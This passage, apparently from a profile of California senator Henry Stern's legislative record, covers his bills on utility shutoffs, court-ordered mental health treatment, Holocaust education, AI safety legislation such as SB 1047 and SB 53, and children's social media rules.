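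His SB 596 (2020), the law on cheaper electricity for medical reasons, helps in the same way because customers who sign up for the medical rate also get advance notice of shutoffs.

Utilities shut off power across Southern California during the January 2025 fires, and that spring a group of bills on shutoffs passed the Senate's energy committee. Senator Henry Stern's office promoted them in its *Press Releases* as a way to protect ratepayers and improve communication. Stern's own bill on communications during shutoffs, SB 559 (2025), failed, but AB 777 (2025), which he cosponsored, became law. It deals with food assistance after disasters and utilities' role in it, which matters to families whose food spoils during a long blackout.

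Newsom also signed SB 582 (2025), which deals with the licensing of health and care facilities during emergencies and disasters. A nursing home's license covers a particular building, so if that building burns, the operator has to deal with a licensing problem as well as find housing for the residents.

Stern also helped win an extra $250 million in the 2019–2020 budget for services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. He asked for another $400 million the next year. The pandemic ended that effort, but the state did not cut the existing funds.

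### Court-ordered treatment

Stern's mental illness bills cover people who are very ill and refuse care or get it only after an arrest. AB 1976 (2020) expanded Laura's Law, which lets a judge order someone with severe mental illness to follow a treatment plan while living in the community. California passed the law in 2002, after a patient at a Nevada County clinic killed Laura Wilcox, a 19-year-old who worked there.

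At first, counties had to opt in to the program. AB 1976 requires them to offer it unless they formally opt out and explain why. The Senate Democrats' biography slightly overstates this by saying the law requires counties to run a program. Susan Eggman, then in the Assembly, was the bill's author, and Stern was a coauthor. Newsom signed it.

Supporters say that some people with psychosis don't believe they are ill, so voluntary services don't reach them until they are in a hospital or jail. A judge's order may persuade them to accept help earlier, and is less restrictive than locking them in a ward. The order does not itself allow forced medication. Someone who refuses treatment can be taken to a hospital and held for evaluation, usually for no more than 72 hours.

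Civil liberties and disability rights groups object that the law can bring people before a judge even if they have committed no crime and can still make their own medical decisions. They also argue that fear of a court order keeps people away from clinics, and that counties should first pay for enough voluntary care.

The evidence on compulsory outpatient treatment is a reason for caution. Three randomized trials, two in the United States and one in England, found no clear drop in hospital stays. Nonrandomized studies of New York's program found better results, but New York also put a lot of money into services, which may well do more good than the order to accept treatment.

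### Mental illness in jails and courts

SB 820 (2025) deals with people jailed on misdemeanor charges whom courts have found incompetent to stand trial, meaning they are too ill to understand the case or help their lawyer. Before Stern's SB 317 (2021), judges could hold these defendants for treatment until they were fit for trial, and some waited in jail longer than any sentence they faced. SB 317 ended that practice and directed judges toward outpatient treatment, diversion or dismissal.

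Under it, people could still spend weeks in jail without medication while a judge decided what to do with them. Senator Henry Stern's office said SB 820 would give them "a chance to receive lifesaving medication while in jail." That wording is mild, because jails can already medicate people who agree to it, and the difficult cases are people who refuse.

Supporters say that leaving someone in a cell with untreated psychosis is itself cruel, and that the illness can get worse with every week of delay. Opponents say that these drugs can have serious side effects, and that the person has not been convicted and is accused only of a minor offense. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed forced medication to make a defendant fit for trial only under strict conditions, including an important government interest in the prosecution, which is hard to show for a misdemeanor. Since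 SB 317, California no longer treats these defendants to make them fit for trial, so the case for medicating them has to rest on their health or the danger they pose. SB 820 is easiest to defend when a judge reviews each case and the medication leads to care outside the jail. GovBuddy lists the bill as signed and dates its last action to October 3, 2025.

SB 483 (2025) would have changed the rules for mental health diversion. Under a 2018 law, a judge can pause a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, then dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. Supporters say treatment prevents more crime than a short jail term. Many prosecutors complain that judges grant diversion in serious cases and that treatment plans can be inadequate. Defense lawyers and civil liberties groups answer that each new condition on diversion leaves more mentally ill people in jail, especially where treatment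 places are scarce.

The bill passed the Senate in 2025. CalMatters' *Bills* lists its last hearing as June 4 of that year, and GovBuddy shows no progress beyond the Senate. It probably died when the session ended in August 2026.

### Voting and Holocaust education

After his early laws on mail ballots and voter registration, Stern turned to legislation on Holocaust education. SB 1277 (2024) put a statewide teachers' collaborative on Holocaust and genocide education into law. SB 472 (2025) added a notice to schools, a survey of what they teach and a grant program. Newsom signed both bills.

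### The bills signed in 2026

In 2026 Governor Newsom signed all nine bills that Stern sent him. Stern's office says this was the first year in which all of his bills that reached the governor became law. That was better than 2025, when Newsom signed at least five and vetoed SB 616, but it is less remarkable than it sounds. Newsom has vetoed roughly 15% of bills in recent years, and at that rate a legislator who sends him nine has almost a one-in-four chance of having them all signed. The record also excludes bills that die in the legislature. CalMatters counts 43 measures that Stern introduced in the 2025–2026 session, 12 of which had failed.

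Two of the nine bills deal with wildfire. SB 1079 creates a Fire Innovation Unit within Cal Fire, and SB 1370 provides a combined, faster review for certain wildfire mitigation projects. Another of the nine, SB 1387, covers Jewish identity in the demographic data that state agencies collect and report. All three passed both houses on August 31, the last day of the session. Twilla (2026), in *Senate Daily Summary*, records final Senate votes of 40–0, 39–0 and 38–0, so Republicans supported them too.

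SB 1359, the Natural Gas Ratepayer Transparency Act, is very likely a fourth. It gives the Public Utilities Commission regular information on the risks and costs of replacing or upgrading gas infrastructure, and on which customers would pay. In CalMatters' *Senate Floor* (2026), a transcript of the August 30 session, Stern said the commission would get this information "without any mandates" and that changes in the Assembly had removed much of the opposition. The bill could still matter for Aliso Canyon, because the state can't plan to use less gas without knowing which pipes it will need to keep. SB 1300, his bill on international climate agreements, may be another of the nine.

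## What is his record on technology and AI?

Stern's best-documented link to AI safety is that he coauthored SB 1047 (2024), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against disasters. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, authored the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists Stern, Richard Roth and Susan Rubio as its Senate coauthors. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Stern also put his name to two narrower AI bills by other members, but most of his own work on technology is about children and social media.

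### What SB 1047 would have done

The final bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models that a company had spent $10 million modifying, according to a news article reproduced on Longterm Wiki. When Wiener presented the bill in April 2024, he told senators that nobody had yet built a system that powerful.

The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version, gives the main examples: a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. The bill also covered a model that did that much damage on its own, through conduct that would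 be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

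The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Fines applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and a first fine could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that just met the cost threshold, the limit was about $10 million.

The bill also barred companies from silencing or punishing employees who reported safety problems to the state. It set up plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups that can't afford to train large models.

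Early versions of the bill were stricter. A developer would have had to certify before training, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities, or else adopt a long list of safeguards. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates. Wiener dropped the perjury penalty and the office in August after AI companies objected.

### From the first hearing to the veto

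Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Its first hearing was on April 2 in the Senate Judiciary Committee, on which Stern sits. The transcript, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), shows Wiener accepting amendments that added coauthors, and Stern was probably one of them. The committee approved the bill 9–0. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that Stern and every other Democrat voted yes and the two Republicans did not vote. Stern did not speak during the discussion, and he seems to have made no public statement on AI safety elsewhere.

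The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21, and the Assembly passed it 48–16 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, 30–9. By then Wiener and the committees had amended the text ten times. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### The arguments over SB 1047

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern machine learning, endorsed the bill. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Hinton calling for "legislation with real teeth." Wiener argued that the largest AI companies had already promised to test their models, so the bill mostly turned their promises into law.

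He also argued against waiting for Congress, which he said had passed nothing comparable on social media or data privacy. Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old head of the youth group Encode Justice, similarly said at the April hearing that society had already failed to rein in social media and that her friends had grown addicted to it.

The California Chamber of Commerce preferred federal rules and called the bill's requirements confusing and infeasible (CalChamber, 2024). Its lobbyist told the committee that developers would be liable even when someone else "jailbreaks" a model, or bypasses its safeguards. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, wrote that the bill would limit competition and slow innovation. Its witness, Jess Meyers, said that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the companies that build the models, and that nobody can foresee all of a model's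 dangers before training it.

The complaint about foresight was a good one, because early versions called for developers to vouch for a model that did not exist yet. The final version sensibly used reasonable care, a standard courts already apply in negligence cases. The complaint about competition was weaker. Meyers argued that the bill would protect established companies from new ones, but few startups can spend $100 million training a model. Wiener pointed out that the association's members included Google, Meta and Amazon, the companies the bill would supposedly have helped.

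Senator Dave Min, a Democrat, questioned whether California could hire people who understood the technology well enough to enforce the law. Wiener replied that companies would do the testing and would need no license or advance approval from the state. Senator Roger Niello, a Republican, said California's rules would do little to stop dangerous models built elsewhere. This is true of models made abroad, but many leading AI companies are in California, so the state had more influence over AI than over most global problems.

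Thomas Umberg, the committee's chair, warned that 10^26 operations would soon be an outdated measure. He suggested letting a state agency change it, and the final bill allowed this starting in 2027.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on how people would use a model, so a large system doing routine work would face the same strict rules as one making critical decisions.

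A model's size is a crude measure of its danger, but it is easy to check, and using it spares small companies the cost of compliance. Newsom's point about smaller models is also a reason to regulate more of them, and the industry wanted that even less.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend rules for frontier models. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It defines a frontier model by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, which Newsom had evidently come to accept.

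SB 53 relies more on openness and less on liability. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute, but does not require a shutdown switch or yearly outside audits. New York legislators Gounardes and Bores used the signing to press for their own bill, the RAISE Act, which would also make developers plan for safety (*Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025).

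Another 2025 bill, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, took a voluntary approach. *AI Bills Incoming*, from McNerney's office, describes panels of AI experts, accredited by the attorney general, that could certify companies willing to meet their standards. Neither SB 53 nor SB 813 was Stern's bill.

### Other AI bills

Stern coauthored AB 1831 (2024), a bill by Assemblymember Marc Berman that Newsom signed on the day he vetoed SB 1047. California's law on child sexual abuse images had covered only images of real children, which made it hard to prosecute people who used AI to generate such images. AB 1831 extended the law to AI-generated images. Its constitutionality is less clear, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on realistic images made without any real child. Prosecutions will probably be easiest to defend when the images are also legally obscene.

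Stern also coauthored SB 243 (2025), Senator Steve Padilla's law on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. Operators must keep the chatbots from showing minors sexual content and remind minors that they are talking to software, according to Assemblymember Wicks's office (2026). They must also warn that the chatbots may not be suitable for minors. The law requires a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide, a subject parents had raised after teenagers who confided in chatbots killed themselves. Families can sue companies that break the law.

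The law was a modest start, since a reminder that a chatbot is software may do little for a lonely teenager who already knows it. Padilla followed within months with SB 300 (2026), a bill to strengthen the law, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in January in *Companion chatbots* (2026). In April the committee voted 13–0 to approve SB 1119 (2026), another bill building on SB 243. The committee's *Agenda* (2025) lists 13 members, including Stern, so he presumably voted for it.

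He also voted in committee for SB 887 (2026), which deals with the environmental review of data centers. The bill is close to his usual work on energy because data centers, which run AI and other online services, use a lot of electricity.

### Children and social media

Stern has said much more about social media than about AI. In August 2022, he and Jim Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, supported AB 2408 in a CalMatters opinion article, *California can end social media's immoral ploys to keep children clicking*. The bill, by Republican Jordan Cunningham and Democrat Buffy Wicks, would have let public prosecutors sue the largest platforms over features that addict children. A company that looked for such features and quickly removed them would have owed no penalties.

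Stern and Steyer based their argument on the ordinary duty not to harm others, the same duty that leads shops to put warning signs on slippery floors. They cited leaked Facebook research that found "problematic use" in 5.8% to 8% of 14-year-olds. That figure shows that many children have trouble putting their phones down, but not how much of the trouble comes from the platforms' design.

The article also named Robert Hertzberg as the only Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee who had not voted for the bill. Hertzberg had beaten Stern in the county supervisor primary two months earlier and was campaigning in the runoff. AB 2408 died in the Senate Appropriations Committee that month.

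In 2024 Stern wrote two bills on the subject. SB 1444 would have required large social media platforms to work with outside safety software. A parent or the child could choose a company to receive the child's data and manage the account's settings, contacts and content, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Let Parents Choose Protection Act of 2024* (2024). The software could, for example, alert parents when a stranger offered their child drugs.

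Supporters called the bill Sammy's Law, after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died in 2021 after taking a pill containing fentanyl that he got through Snapchat. Orange County Coast quoted another parent, who said their son got a fatal dose without going past the front yard. A similar bill, SB 845 (2023), had not become law. Stern missed the April hearing on Sammy's Law because of Passover, so Min presented it for him. The committee passed it 9–0, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Sammy's Law pushes past state Senate Judiciary Committee*.

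The technology industry objected that parents could already set time limits and block sites. CCIA (2024), an association of computer and communications companies, told lawmakers in a letter that families didn't need third-party apps for this. But the existing controls are of limited use to a parent whose child has accounts on several platforms, each with its own settings. Privacy is a better objection, because the bill would have sent children's private data to another set of companies, and some teenagers have good reasons to keep their messages from their parents. SB 1444 never passed the Senate, according to Open States' *Let Parents Choose Protection Act of 2024*.

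Stern's other 2024 bill, SB 1504, did better. California already required platforms to give users a way to report cyberbullying. SB 1504 was meant to make platforms respond to each report and disclose what they decided. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Cyberbullying Protection Act* (2024), the version the committee considered in April also let minors sue and raised the maximum penalty tenfold. Republican senator Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh was a coauthor.

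A *Media Advisory* from Senator Stern's office quotes a high school freshman who said boys had harassed her on Discord, a messaging service, when she was 11. She said she reported them but never heard back, and she called the bill "essentially customer service for children." Common Sense Media praised the bill's passage through both houses, and Newsom signed it.

### AB 1709

On August 31, 2026, Stern presented AB 1709 to the Senate for its author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal. Assembly bills need a senator to present them. The CalMatters transcript first gives the number as AB 179, a transcription error.

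AB 1709 was originally much broader. In June it would have barred children under 16 from having accounts on platforms with addictive feeds, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Covered platforms* (2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group, worked with lawmakers to change it so that children could keep their accounts. The final version stops platforms from giving users under 16 features such as endless scrolling and autoplay videos, and sets up a commission to advise on online safety.

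Stern told the Senate that younger adolescents are "uniquely susceptible to manipulative engagement systems." He cited companies' internal documents, and studies that link problematic social media use with anxiety, depression and poor sleep. Such links don't prove that the platforms caused the problems, since unhappy children may also spend more time online. But AB 1709 would still be reasonable even if the harm were fairly small, because a child loses little when videos no longer play automatically.

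He also stressed that the bill regulated "product design, not speech." The distinction matters because technology companies often challenge these laws under the First Amendment. They can argue that choosing what to show a user is a form of speech, but that argument is stronger for a recommended feed than for autoplay.

The timing was good politically. Meta had agreed the week before to pay $18 billion to settle states' claims that its products harm children, and to make similar changes itself, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 39–0. Newsom signed it on September 10 as part of a package of 13 bills on children's online safety, MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reported.

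Opponents had warned that restrictions on social media could cut young people, especially those in marginalized groups, off from friends and support. Stern told the Senate that the bill did not ban access. However, CalMatters reports that a company can also comply by keeping users under 16 off its platform. Most large platforms probably won't want to lose those users, but a smaller one might find it cheaper to exclude them than to build them a separate version.
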